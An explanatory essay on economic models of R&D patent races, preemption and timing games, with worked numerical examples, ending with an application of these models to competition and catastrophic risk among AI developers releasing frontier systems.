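*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers 1985) describes such a contest, in which each firm commits a sum to research, the one that commits more wins, and neither gets its money back. No pair of fixed sums is an equilibrium. If A commits 30, B will commit slightly more, and A would then have done better to commit nothing or to outspend B. In equilibrium, the firms therefore choose their spending at random. If the winner receives 100 and the loser 10, each firm commits an amount between 0 and 90, with every amount equally likely. On average each spends 45, so their combined spending equals the gap of 90 between the prizes, and each can expect to end up with only the 10 it would have received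 for losing without spending anything.

Whether a real race looks more like this or more like the random-discovery model depends partly on how closely the rivals' luck is linked. If A and B try unrelated methods, B may succeed early while A is stuck. If both use the same method, it will turn out to need the same amount of work from each, and whoever does that work first wins. Vickers found that as rivals' luck becomes more closely linked, fewer firms stay active, but research effort rises only under some conditions. So when two laboratories use the same method, treating their chances as independent may be misleading.

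### What another rival changes

Loury assumed that each firm pays for its research up front, and found that each firm chooses a lower speed as the number of rivals rises. Lee and Wilde assumed that each firm pays as it goes and stops paying when somebody wins, which reverses the result, so each firm chooses a higher speed as the number of rivals rises.

In the up-front version below, each developer pays 100h² once at the start instead of every year. Every loser receives 10.

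| Number of developers | Speed of each, paying up front | Average wait | Speed of each, paying as they go | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.337 | 1.5 years | 0.333 | 1.5 years |
| **3** | 0.310 | 1.1 years | 0.374 | 0.9 years |
| **4** | 0.284 | 0.9 years | 0.393 | 0.6 years |

If a developer pays up front, each new rival lowers the chance that its investment will win. If it pays as it goes, it decides how much to spend by comparing the value of winning now with the value of staying in the race. New rivals reduce the value of staying, which for A falls from 33 with one rival to 25 with two and 21 with three, so A has more to gain from an immediate discovery.

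The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns total spending and the other spending per year. Vickers notes that a firm that spends faster in a more crowded race may still spend less overall, since the race ends sooner. In the version with running costs, A's expected total discounted spending falls from 14.5 in a race of two to 11.4 in a race of three and 9.2 in a race of four. In both versions, as rivals join, each developer spends less in total, the developers together spend more, and the discovery comes sooner.

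Vickers found it hard to choose between the two models and combined them. In the combined model, a firm buys laboratories at the start and pays researchers until the race ends, and another rival can either raise or lower the firm's effort. To predict how A will react to a new competitor, an analyst can sort A's costs into up-front and running costs. A data centre that A has built and cannot resell is an up-front cost, while salaries and rented computing power are running costs. The larger the share of running costs, the more likely A is to speed up.

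Lee and Wilde's change did not affect Loury's conclusions about waste. Each firm still invests too much when the number of firms is fixed, and free entry still attracts too many firms.

### Whether the established firm or the newcomer pushes harder

So far A and B have been identical. Now suppose A already sells a profitable product, B sells nothing, and a patent on a rival technology would let B enter A's market.

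In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Gilbert and Newbery argued that A, the incumbent monopolist, will win the race against B, a potential entrant, because A has more to lose. For example, the market might be worth 100 to A if it gets the patent and remains a monopolist, but only 40 to each firm if B gets the patent and competition lowers prices. A would spend up to 60 to win, the difference between 100 and 40, while B would spend no more than 40. Gilbert and Newbery treated the race as an auction, so A wins by spending just over 40. A may never use the technology, since the patent is valuable to it mainly because it keeps B out.

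Reinganum reached the opposite conclusion in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983). In that model, the date of discovery is uncertain, and A keeps earning money from its old product until somebody succeeds. A's success would end those earnings, whereas B has none to lose. Economists call this the *replacement effect*. When the innovation is so good that the winner takes over the whole market, A invests less than B and is more likely to lose.

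Both effects appear if we add A's old product to the effort calculation. The product earns 8 a year until the discovery, and the other costs are the same as before. In the first row below, A gets 100 if it wins, and each gets 40 if B wins. In the second row, the winner takes over the market and gets 100, and the loser gets 10.

| If B wins | A's speed | B's speed | More likely to win |
|---|---|---|---|
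| **A and B share the market** | 0.167 | 0.155 | A, the established firm |
| **B takes over the market** | 0.277 | 0.324 | B, the newcomer |

In the first row, A would lose more from B's success than B would gain, and this slightly outweighs A's wish to keep its old income for longer. In the second row, A and B have the same gap of 90 between winning and losing, so the only difference is A's old income, which makes A slower.

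The results differ largely because A can make its old profits last longer by holding back in a race with random discovery, but not in an auction. If A slows down in the race, the discovery probably comes later, whereas in the auction B takes the patent if A does not. Reinganum therefore attributed the difference to uncertainty. Gilbert and Newbery replied that the order of moves was responsible, because in their model A can commit to spending enough to make B's effort pointless, while in Reinganum's the two firms choose at the same time. They also constructed a case with no uncertainty about discovery in which B is still more likely to win.

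Vickers reviewed the exchange and concluded that both assumptions matter. An established firm that can credibly commit first might keep a newcomer out even when discovery is uncertain. But the established firm may not move first because, as Reinganum pointed out, it may not know that a newcomer exists until the newcomer has already invested.

Even where A has more to lose, keeping B out may not be profitable. If B could enter the market through either of two patents, A would have to outbid it for both, spending 80 to protect 60. If several established firms share the market, each benefits when another blocks the newcomer, so each would prefer that another pay. Vickers shows that they can sometimes solve this problem with a joint venture.

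Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, raised a different objection. If the winner can sell or license its patent, the two firms can arrange for one to control both technologies, whoever wins. The patent is then worth the same to both, so the more efficient researcher wins it. Vickers doubts that this would happen often, because competition authorities would probably block a sale that created a monopoly, and because experience often makes the established firm at least as efficient as its challenger.

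To predict how hard a company will race, an analyst most needs to know how much of its present income the new technology would destroy, and how much would remain if a rival got there first. A company with a large business that the technology would replace has a reason to go slowly, but it also has a reason to hurry if it believes a rival will soon replace that business anyway.

### When a small lead ends the contest

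In all the models so far, past effort does not help, so nobody can pull ahead and nobody has a reason to give up.

Fudenberg and colleagues examined a race in which experience does raise the chance of discovery. Two firms do research at the same fixed intensity, and one starts slightly earlier. Research costs more than it is worth until a firm has built up experience. The prize is large enough to support one firm, but not two if both continue to the end. Under these conditions, the later firm drops out at once, however small the other's head start.

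The explanation works backwards from a later stage of the race. As both firms gain experience, the leader is the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even if its rival never quits, so from then on it will not leave. The follower has not reached that point and would lose money by staying, so it would leave. Since spending money until then would gain it nothing, it leaves at the start instead. This is true even if its chance of making the discovery first is almost as good as the leader's, because it can never become the favourite.

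A slight lead drives a rival away only if the prize is too small for both to profit from racing. In the original example, A and B each expect to gain 33 from racing, so B would stay in even if A were slightly ahead. Several rivals can therefore keep racing for a very large prize even when everyone knows who is ahead.

In a model that Harris and Vickers published in 1985, two players take turns deciding how far to move toward a finishing line. Vickers explains that whether one of them gives up depends on how much each values the prize, how patient each is, how efficiently each turns money into progress, and how far each has to go. A player that is further from the line can still drive its rival out if it wants the prize much more, because the rival knows that this player would answer any reasonable effort with a greater one. Usually one player dominates from the start or right after the first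 move, and then moves at the pace it would choose if it had no rival.

Harris and Vickers also considered a player that cares only about stopping its rival from getting the prize. Such a player has an extra strategic advantage. This strengthens a monopolist defending its market, and it would apply equally to a government that mainly wants to prevent a rival from being first.

### How a follower gets back into the race

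A follower has a reason to continue if it can overtake the leader. In a second model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the final one. A lucky follower can make the preliminary invention first and so overtake a more experienced rival. Both firms may therefore compete for a while, even though the prize is too small for both to continue to the end. When one makes the preliminary invention, the other may drop out, even if it was originally in front.

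Stages also change how hard each firm works. In the two-stage race that Grossman and Shapiro studied, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder if the follower catches up. The effort calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose that A and B must each complete two stages, each like the single discovery in the original example, and that the prizes of 100 and 10 come at the end.

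| Position | A's speed | B's speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Both have two stages left** | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| **A has one stage left, B has two** | 0.257 | 0.113 |
| **Both have one stage left** | 0.333 | 0.333 |

When A completes the first stage, its chance of winning rises to 85 percent. A speeds up and B slows down. B's position is worth 10.8, barely more than it will get for losing. The best B can do next is draw level, which would raise that value to 33. If B catches up, A's speed rises by almost a third and B's nearly triples. B never stops completely in this version because a very low speed costs almost nothing. If research had a substantial minimum cost, B might well quit.

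Vickers found similar behaviour in a race with more stages, where firms compete hardest when they are close together and near the end. Vickers also analysed a tug-of-war, in which a firm wins by getting a set number of stages ahead of its rival. In that race, both firms ease off once one has a lead, and the leader very probably wins. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which average effort was also highest when the players were tied.

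These results suggest to an outside observer that a sudden rise in spending may come from a follower catching up rather than from a larger prize. A leader that slows down may have lost interest in the prize, or may no longer feel threatened.

### What rivals can see

Secrecy can also help a follower catch up. In the third model by Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm can advance one step per period at a low cost or two steps at more than twice that cost, and it learns what its rival did only after the period ends. The follower can therefore close the gap before the leader can react.

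Firms A and B compete for a prize of 100, which goes to the firm that has advanced furthest when the race ends. A coin toss decides a tie. One step costs 5 and two steps cost 20. A is one step from the finish and B is two. If A were sure that B had given up, it would take a single step. But B could then sprint two steps and tie, winning 50 on average at a cost of 20. If A always sprinted, B would give up and A's extra spending would be wasted. In equilibrium, A sprints 60 percent of the time and B tries to catch up 30 percent of the time. If B were two steps behind A, it would drop out.

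The shorter the delay in observing a rival, the smaller the lead a follower can make up. With no delay, the slightest lead is decisive again. In this model, openness ends a wasteful race early because the follower can see that it cannot win.

Openness has a different effect in Hinnosaar (2018), *Optimal sequential contests*. Players choose their effort once, one after another, and each player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Total effort rises if later players can see what earlier ones have done. Early players work harder to discourage later ones, who cut back by less than the early players add. Five players who can see earlier efforts spend more in total than 24 who can't. In the standard version with only two players, however, it makes no difference whether the second can see the first player's effort.

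Whether openness calms a race depends on what rivals can do with the information. It helps when a follower can see that it is beaten and stop spending. It can intensify the race when developers use a public show of effort, such as a huge equipment order, to scare off firms that have not yet committed.

Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) study rivals who do not know whether an innovation is feasible and who learn the outcome of an investment only after a delay. Investment in this setting alternates between periods of steady decline and complete pauses, so a rival that has stopped spending may be waiting for results rather than leaving the race.

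### When one race follows another

A developer that wins one race usually has to enter the next, and its incentives depend on how fiercely the firms compete in between. Suppose firm A can make a product for 8 and firm B for 10, and a new process would cut the cost to 6. If the two compete purely on price, the cheaper producer sells at just under its rival's cost. With the new process, A could charge almost 10 and earn about 4 per unit, while B could charge almost 8 and earn about 2. The loser of the race earns nothing. If they would sell similar quantities, the new process is worth about twice as much to A, which is already ahead.

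Vickers found that this holds generally under pure price competition, unless the new process is so good that even a monopolist using it would charge less than A's current cost. In that case A and B have equal incentives. When competition is milder, so that both firms stay in business whoever wins, the firm that is behind can have more to gain if the original cost gap and the improvement are both small. Over a series of races, intense competition can therefore make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition can let the firms keep overtaking each other. Fierce price competition between AI developers would not, by itself, show that the lead will keep changing hands.

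## How to find the date at which someone will go first

The effort models leave out the choice of a release date. Often a developer could release its product today. Each month of further work would improve the product but give a rival another chance to release first. Timing games model this trade-off.

### The release date without a rival

Suppose that A's product works with probability 1 − e^(−t/12) if A releases it after t months. That is 39 percent after six months, 63 percent after a year and 86 percent after two years. Release costs 40 whether or not the product works, and success pays the leader 100. On the day of release, the product is worth

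100 × (1 − e^(−t/12)) − 40.

A discounts at 1 percent a month, so to find the value at the start it multiplies this amount by e^(−0.01t).

Without a rival, A should keep working as long as another month adds more value than the delay loses. After a year, another month of work raises the expected prize of 23 by about 3, while the delay loses 1 percent of it, or about 0.23. The gain and the loss are equal, at about 0.5 each, after about 33 months, so A releases then, with a 94 percent chance of success. The release is worth 53.6 on that date, or 38.5 when discounted to the start.

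### The same product with a rival

Now suppose that B has an equally good product. Whoever releases first becomes the leader, and the other becomes the follower. At the time of the first release, the follower's position is worth 10, after subtracting the follower's costs and averaging over whether the leader's product succeeds or fails.

| Month of first release | Chance that it works | Worth of leading | Worth of following |
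|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | 39% | −1 | 10 |
| **8.3** | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| **12** | 63% | 23 | 10 |
| **24** | 86% | 46 | 10 |
| **33** | 94% | 54 | 10 |

If A plans to release in month 33, B can release in month 32. B's product is slightly weaker, but this barely reduces the value of leading, and B gets 53 instead of 10. A can foresee this and would rather release in month 31, but then B would do best to release in month 30. The same reasoning rules out every date at which leading is worth more than following, because whoever expected to come second would move slightly earlier.

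The developers stop trying to release before each other at 8.3 months, because any earlier than that, each would rather be second. At 8.3 months the product has a 50 percent chance of working, leading and following are both worth 10, and one of the developers releases. Fudenberg and Tirole call this result *rent equalization*, where a rent is the profit from a favourable position. Going first would still be an advantage at later dates, but the developers lose that advantage by competing to release earlier.

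The two are equally likely to go first, but they should not go together. *Investment under uncertainty, competition and regulation* (Nguyen Huu, 2018) shows, in a model of two investors, that investing together at the crossing point is worth less than either leading or following. In many models, a coin toss decides who goes first.

Each developer's position is now worth 9.2 at the start, compared with 38.5 for a developer alone. Part of the difference arises because two developers have to share the opportunity. If they agreed to wait until month 33 and then toss a coin for first place, each could expect about 23. The rest of the fall, from 23 to 9, is rent dissipation, the value lost to haste. The product is also about eight times as likely to fail, and the calculation counts only the releasing developer's own loss from failure, not any harm to its rival or to others.

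In general, someone releases as soon as the chance of success reaches

(release cost + follower payoff) / leader's prize,

which here is (40 + 10)/100. The discount rate does not appear, so two very patient developers would release as early as two impatient ones. The size of the prize matters much more than it does to a lone developer. If success paid 200, a developer alone would release in month 29 instead of month 33. With a rival, someone would release after 3.5 months, with only a 25 percent chance of success.

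A more valuable second place delays the first release. If second place were worth 30, the first release would come after 14 months, and if it were worth 50, after 28. Above about 54, following would be worth more than leading even in month 33, so each developer would wait for the other to release first.

### What changes when firms can react

The argument assumes that B can change its plans when it sees what A is doing. In *On the diffusion of new technology*, firms instead fix their dates at the start. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, point out that this is equivalent to a game in which neither firm can observe the other's actions.

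Suppose firms A and B can each adopt a process that lowers their production costs. Each now earns 5 a month. A firm that adopts alone earns 9 a month while its rival earns 3, and once both have adopted, each earns 6. Adoption costs 400 at first, and the price falls by about 4 percent a month. At a discount rate of 1 percent a month, earning 5 a month forever is worth 500.

If the firms commit to dates, one adopts in month 40 and the other in month 47. The first gets a total value of 527 and the second gets 516, but the second has no reason to adopt before the first. Its rival will adopt in month 40 regardless, so moving to month 39 would give it only one month as the sole firm with the process, and the extra profit would not cover the higher price. Reinganum (1981), in *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology*, shows that identical firms also adopt one after another in larger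 industries, as long as the process is worth less to a firm when more of its rivals already have it.

If the firms can react to each other, adopting just before a rival is much more profitable. Once B has adopted in month 39, A does best to wait until month 47, when the price has fallen further, instead of adopting in month 40. B therefore gets eight months alone instead of one. A has the same incentive to adopt before B, so the first adoption moves earlier, to month 17, when leading and following are both worth 481.

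| | First adoption | Second adoption | Value to the first | Value to the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms commit to dates** | Month 40 | Month 47 | 527 | 516 |
| **Firms react, and one preempts** | Month 17 | Month 47 | 481 | 481 |
| **Firms react, and both wait** | Month 75 | Month 75 | 538 | 538 |

The preempting firm pays about 200 for a process that would have cost it 80 in month 40. Both firms are worse off than if nobody had invented the process, because they would have kept their 500.

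Rent equalization is a result about two firms. Fudenberg and Tirole found that it does not carry over to larger groups in general.

### When both can wait

The last row of the table, where both firms adopt in month 75, is also an equilibrium. That is the best date for adopting together, and each firm gets 538 if both wait for it. If A goes first instead, it can get at most 527, by adopting in month 40, because B will respond in month 47 and end A's advantage. A therefore waits if it expects B to wait, and the same is true of B. Adopting together at any date from about month 50 to month 75 is an equilibrium for the same reason.

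Fudenberg and Tirole show that such late adoption is possible only if the gain from preemption is small enough. If a sole adopter earned 11 a month instead of 9, adopting early would be worth 544, and waiting would no longer be an equilibrium. Even when waiting is an equilibrium, each firm has to believe that the other will wait. If A comes to expect B to move in month 45, A wants to move in month 44, and the firms again try to preempt each other until the first adoption date falls to month 17. Fudenberg and Tirole think that firms would probably settle on an equilibrium that is better for both, but the rules of the game don't guarantee it.

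Steg (2018), in *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, gives a test for whether preemption is avoidable. The test uses the lower of the leader and follower payoffs at each date, and finds the date at which this lower payoff has the highest present value. When moving together is no better than leading or following, two players in the same position can never expect more than that present value. If leading is ever worth more, someone will preempt.

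In the adoption example, the lower payoff peaks at 538 in month 75. Leading is never worth more than 538, so the firms can avoid preemption. In the release example, the lower payoff never exceeds 10, because second place is always worth 10. Leading is worth more than 10 at every date after 8.3 months, so A and B cannot avoid preemption, even if they fully understand that it lowers their payoffs.

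### The value of waiting for news

So far we have assumed that developers know how valuable success would be. If that value may rise or fall, a developer has another reason to wait, because by waiting it can avoid spending money on a project that turns out to be worth little. Economists call this benefit the *option value* of delay.

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) models two firms that can each pay once to start a research project. Once started, a project succeeds at a constant hazard rate, and the first firm to succeed gets the whole patent. The patent's value varies randomly over time.

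Suppose a project costs 40 and has a hazard rate of 20 percent a year, the firms discount at 5 percent a year, and the patent's value has no trend but typically moves by 20 percent a year. A firm alone would break even by starting when the patent was worth 50. Under Weeds's formula, it should wait until the patent is worth 93, since the value might fall and the firm cannot recover its 40. With a rival, the leader starts when the patent is worth only 52, so competition removes nearly all of its option value. The other firm waits until the patent is worth 119.

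Leading and following are again worth the same when the leader starts. The leader is more likely to make the discovery, but the follower can wait and invest only if the patent becomes more valuable.

Uncertainty alone therefore does not restore waiting, but the follower's response can. Once A has started, B risks losing the patent while it waits, so B's option to delay is worth less and it joins sooner than it otherwise would. If A would gain too little before B joined, both firms may hold back, even longer than a single firm would, because neither wants to start the race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone sprints near the end. As in the adoption example, preemption is still possible, although both firms do better by waiting.

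### Secret progress

In the release example, A also knows exactly how good B's product is. Real developers usually don't know this about each other. In Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), *Preemption Games with Private Information*, two firms improve their inventions through random advances that they keep secret. Each decides when to stop and apply for a patent, and the first to apply has the advantage.

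A firm stops improving its invention and files for a patent once the invention is good enough, and that threshold falls over time. At the start, B has probably made little progress, and only an unusually large advance would lead it to file, so A can hold out for a valuable invention. If a long time passes and B still has not filed, A has to assume that B is close and that any further advance could lead it to file. A then becomes willing to patent an invention that it would earlier have kept improving.

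If the firms can see each other's progress, they feel this fear immediately. Each knows when the other is close to filing and wants to file first, which makes the other willing to file even sooner. Under fairly general conditions, Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the race lasts longer on average when progress is secret. Firms that shared their information and profits as a team would wait longer still, at least when the loser's payoff does not depend on how good the winning invention is.

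Openness saved wasted effort in the research race where a follower could see that it was beaten and stop spending, but here nobody drops out, and openness leads firms to release a less developed product sooner. Stronger patents may even lead firms to file later if research is costly enough compared with development, because they raise the value of improving the invention before filing, as well as its present value.

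### When a release is also a test

A release can also show the rival whether the rival's own product is likely to work. In the release example, the follower's 10 already includes the value of anything B learns from A. The more B learns, the more second place is worth, and the stronger B's reason to wait. In one model of such learning that Hoppe describes, if the chance of success falls slightly below a critical level, the preemption race turns into a waiting game and both firms become better off.

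*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) applies this idea to the release of AI systems. Two firms can each release a system in the first period, in the second or not at all. Each system may be unsafe. A safe system earns a profit in every period it is on the market. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe, and the firm pays for only part of the damage. The firm can then withdraw the system to prevent further harm.

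A firm that does not release in the first period runs a beta test, a trial before public release. The test never raises a false alarm, but it may miss a danger. The firm keeps the result private, but everyone sees how a public release turns out. If both firms release in the same period, they split the market and any liability equally. If one releases earlier and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other releases.

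Choi and colleagues also let the two risks be correlated. Many AI systems use similar methods or build on the same few models, so a flaw in one may well exist in another.

### When firms rush

Suppose first that beta tests catch every danger, so an early release teaches nobody anything that a test would not. Suppose also that each system has a 70 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns 100 per period if it has the whole market, an unsafe one costs 50, and a firm with a head start keeps 70 percent of the market.

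A firm that releases early alone loses 5 on average, since 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5. If both firms release early, they split the loss and lose 2.5 each. Together, the two firms would do best to wait. But a head start is worth an extra 20 in the second period if both systems turn out to be safe. If the rival's system is unsafe, the firm will have the market to itself even without a head start.

| Correlation between the risks | Chance that B's system is safe if A's is | Expected gain from a head start | What the firms do |
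|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 30% | 1.8 | Both wait |
| **0.5** | 65% | 3.9 | Both wait or both rush |
| **1** | 100% | 6.0 | Both rush |

The third column shows why similar technologies make rushing more likely. If A's system is safe and B's works similarly, B's is probably safe too, so A expects to face a competitor in the second period. The more likely that competition is, the more A gains by reaching customers first.

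With a correlation of 1, the head start is worth more than the loss of 5, so each firm releases early whatever it expects the other to do. Each ends up with 12.5 but would have had 15 if both had waited.

With a correlation of 0.5, a firm would not release early alone, because it would lose 5 to gain 3.9. But if it expects its rival to release early, it will too, since its share of the loss is only 2.5 and waiting would leave it with the smaller part of the market. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Such a race can happen under a much wider range of conditions than one in which early release is each firm's best choice whatever its rival does, and it can happen even when the two systems' risks are unrelated.

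### When each waits for the other

If beta tests miss some dangers, a public release provides information that a test cannot. Suppose the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 75 percent chance that they are unsafe, and tests catch 80 percent of dangers. The other numbers stay the same.

If neither firm releases early, each can expect a payoff of 5.75. If A releases early and B waits, A can expect 5 and B 7.5, because B learns whether its own system is safe without having to release it first. A's early release would raise their combined payoff from 11.5 to 12.5 but lower A's own, so neither firm goes first.

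Similarity between the systems makes a head start more valuable and a rival's release more informative. When a firm learns more from its own test than it would from its rival's experience, it gains little by waiting, and a rival's early release makes it more eager to follow at once. When tests are poor and the systems are very similar, waiting for the rival becomes more attractive. In the race cases that Choi and colleagues examine, more similarity always makes a rush more likely, while better testing can make it more or less likely.

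As the chance of danger rises from about 50%, the firms tend first to rush, then to wait for each other, and finally to stay out of the first period, which is also what they would do if they cooperated. With a larger head start, they rush over a wider range of risk.

These comparisons use the firms' joint profit as the standard. The public may prefer more caution, because the firms do not bear all the harm. Choi and colleagues find that if a catastrophe would do enough damage and the two periods count equally, society does best when neither firm releases early. A standoff in which each firm waits for the other may then hurt the firms but benefit everyone else.

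The analysis also depends heavily on the assumption that a firm can stop an unsafe system from doing more harm by withdrawing it. This is why an early release is a useful experiment for the firm that makes it. If the damage continued after withdrawal, the firm would learn of the danger too late to reduce its own losses, though its rival could still learn from the disaster.

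## How much risk a developer will accept when a disaster would hit everyone

In the release example, second place was worth 10 on every date. That cannot be right if a failed launch would harm both developers, because B's launch could ruin A even if A never launched. A therefore has to weigh the danger of going first against the danger of letting B go first.

### The break-even risk

Suppose that winning safely pays 100, coming second safely pays 10, and a disaster costs each developer 500, whoever caused it. The first launch decides the outcome: if it is safe, the follower's later launch adds no danger. Launching at a risk of r is then worth

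100(1 − r) − 500r = 100 − 600r

to A. How large r can be depends on what A would get by holding back.

If holding back leaves things as they are, A gets 0 by waiting and will accept a risk of disaster of up to 16.7 percent. If B would otherwise launch at a risk of 20 percent, waiting is worth 10 × 0.8 − 500 × 0.2 = −92, and A will accept up to 32 percent. If there is an even chance that B would hold back too, waiting is worth −46, and A will accept up to 24 percent.

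In the second case, A might well launch at a risk of 30 percent, because it would expect to lose 80 by launching and 92 by waiting. But launching would create more danger than it prevented.

A worse disaster restrains A, but only up to a point.

| Cost of a disaster to each | A's limit if B would hold back | A's limit if there is an even chance that B goes | A's limit if B would go at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
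| **500** | 16.7% | 24.3% | 32.0% |
| **5,000** | 2.0% | 11.7% | 21.4% |
| **50,000** | 0.2% | 10.2% | 20.1% |

If A is certain that B would launch at a risk of q, its limit is

q + (1 − q) × 90/(100 + D),

where D is the cost of a disaster to each. The second term is the extra danger that A will create for the sake of the gap of 90 between the prizes. It is 12 percentage points when D is 500, and it shrinks toward nothing as D grows. The first term stays, because A cannot escape B's risk by holding back. With an even chance that B goes, the limit tends to half of B's risk. It tends to zero only if A is sure that B would wait.

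### Why the disaster can drop out of the decision

In Tan's model, the size of the disaster has no effect on when somebody launches. Tan first published the argument in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026.

Let V be the total value of a safe AGI, S the follower's share of it, π the chance that a launch is safe, and I the cost of launching. The payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

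As in other preemption games, somebody launches once leading is worth as much as following. The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when we set them equal. What remains is the *preemption threshold*, the value of V at which the race ends:

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

A developer that asked only whether a launch was worthwhile in itself would compare the leader payoff with zero. That gives the *survival threshold*:

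V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Launching in this range has a negative expected payoff, but letting the rival launch has a worse one.

The prizes of 100 and 10 correspond to V = 110 and S = 1/11. With a 20 percent risk and the release cost of 40 from the earlier example, leading is worth −60 and following is worth −92, so A and B are inside the region. The last column below gives the value at which they would launch if they decided together and counted both losses.

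| Cost of a disaster to each | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Joint threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 61 | 83 | 100 |
| **500** | 61 | 193 | 300 |
| **5,000** | 61 | 1,430 | 2,550 |

The region widens as the disaster gets worse, because the survival threshold rises while the preemption threshold stays where it is. (Tan's proof subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, which reverses a sign, but the conclusion holds.)

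Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike survives, so waiting is worth about 0 and the damage from war counts only against striking. A more destructive war therefore raises the threshold for striking. The two cases differ because players expect different things of their rivals, which is also why A could expect either 0 or −92 from holding back. A state that believed an attack was hours away would be in A's position.

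Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alarms everyone, would do little to slow the race, because it would only raise the players' estimates of D, the harm a disaster would cause. But it could also lower their estimates of π, the chance of a safe launch, which does not cancel out of the formula because a failed launch wins no prize. If π fell from 80 to 60 percent, the preemption threshold in the example would rise from 61 to 81. By Tan's own formula, then, a warning shot would delay a launch if it made players think failure was more likely, and not just more harmful.

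### The same moment and the same risk

Tan's algebra compares A launching now with B launching now at the same risk. It does not include a payoff for the case in which both wait.

That omission matters most inside the suicide region. Suppose that no amount of testing could bring the risk below 20 percent. Leading would always be worth −60 and a permanent halt would be worth 0, so A would launch only if it expected B to. Both a rush and a halt are then equilibria. Tan assumes that the rival will advance by default because the race is already under way, and the result depends on that assumption. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who study the choice before the race begins, find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the first-mover advantage.

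In other models, a firm can reduce the danger by holding back, so the size of the risk matters again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research, so a leader can lower it by pausing. The two firms race when the risk is low, may either race or hold back when it is moderate, and hold back when it is high. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that when risk is high relative to profit, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

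Tan's argument is stronger when testing keeps making a launch safer. In the example, leading becomes worth more than a permanent halt once the risk falls below 10 percent. If A plans to launch when the risk is down to 1 percent, B does better by launching slightly earlier, and the two keep undercutting each other as in the release example. Each step adds so little risk that the chance of disaster is almost the same whether a developer leads or follows, so it barely affects the decision. But the steps add up, and leading and following are worth the same only when the risk reaches 56 percent. Each developer then expects to lose 273, and a worse disaster would not change the 56 percent.

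Real developers may not be able to overtake each other in such small steps. To launch before B, A might have to skip a round of tests that would have removed a percentage point of risk. If the loss from a disaster is 500, A gains by skipping the tests, and the developers keep undercutting each other until the risk is close to 50 percent. If the loss is more than about 4,900, neither developer ever gains by skipping them, and the undercutting does not begin. The size of the loss therefore drops out of Tan's result only if a developer can get ahead while adding almost no risk. Applying the result to a real race requires estimating how much risk a developer would add by launching just before its rival.

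The rival's risk may also differ because the rival would launch later. If B would wait until its risk was 5 percent, A's limit would be about 19 percent with a disaster cost of 500, and less than 7 percent with a cost of 5,000. A developer that cites its rival to justify a dangerous launch today has to estimate the rival's risk on the day the rival would launch.

### When A's launch does not stop B's

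We have assumed so far that a safe launch by A removes the danger from B. That could happen if A gained a decisive capability and used it to stop B, or if A's success taught B how to launch safely. Otherwise, B may still launch with a 20 percent risk of disaster, and A faces that risk whether or not it launches first.

Suppose that A could finish its own system safely if it let B go first. Then A should go first only if its risk is below

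90/(100 + D),

which is 15 percent when D is 500. That is less than half of the 32 percent that A would accept if its launch replaced B's, and it tends to zero as the disaster gets worse. Here B's risk cancels, and the size of the disaster counts. Tan's conclusion therefore depends on the first safe launch ending the danger as well as the race.

In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one of three laboratories destroys what all three stand to gain. Each laboratory takes some account of the danger its own speed creates, since it would suffer too, but ignores the harm to the other two. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if the laboratories race and 4 percent if they follow a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research.

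Gan then asks how much of that difference comes from the contest for the prize and how much from the harm that each laboratory ignores. The answer depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first eliminates more than 90 percent of the difference. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent, or 44 percent if racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead. The prize therefore seems to be only part of the problem, especially when the danger is moderate, though Gan takes both the speed and the danger of racing as inputs.

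### "We are safer than they are"

A may believe that its own launch would be less dangerous than B's. Suppose it puts its own risk at 10 percent and B's at 20 percent, and a disaster costs 500. Leaving out the release cost, going first is worth 40 and waiting is worth −92, a difference of 132. The prizes account for 82 of this. The other 50 is what Tan calls the *saviour premium*, the cost of a disaster multiplied by the difference between the two risks:

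D × (π_self − π_rival).

The saviour premium grows with the size of the disaster, unlike the term that cancels. If a disaster cost 5,000, the premium would be 500. The developer that fears a disaster most therefore has the strongest reason to hurry, as long as it trusts itself more than its rival. With a release cost of 40 and no payoff for second place, A's preemption threshold in Tan's formula is below zero, so A would launch even a worthless technology to keep B from launching first.

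A developer may be right to believe that its launch would be safer than a rival's. Amodei (2026), who heads the AI developer Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, what safeguards they test, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, two developers could present very different risks. Suppose A's launch carries a 10 percent chance of disaster and B's carries 20 percent. If A's launch would replace B's rather than add to it, A halves the danger to everyone by going first, and should do so even if it doesn't care about the prize.

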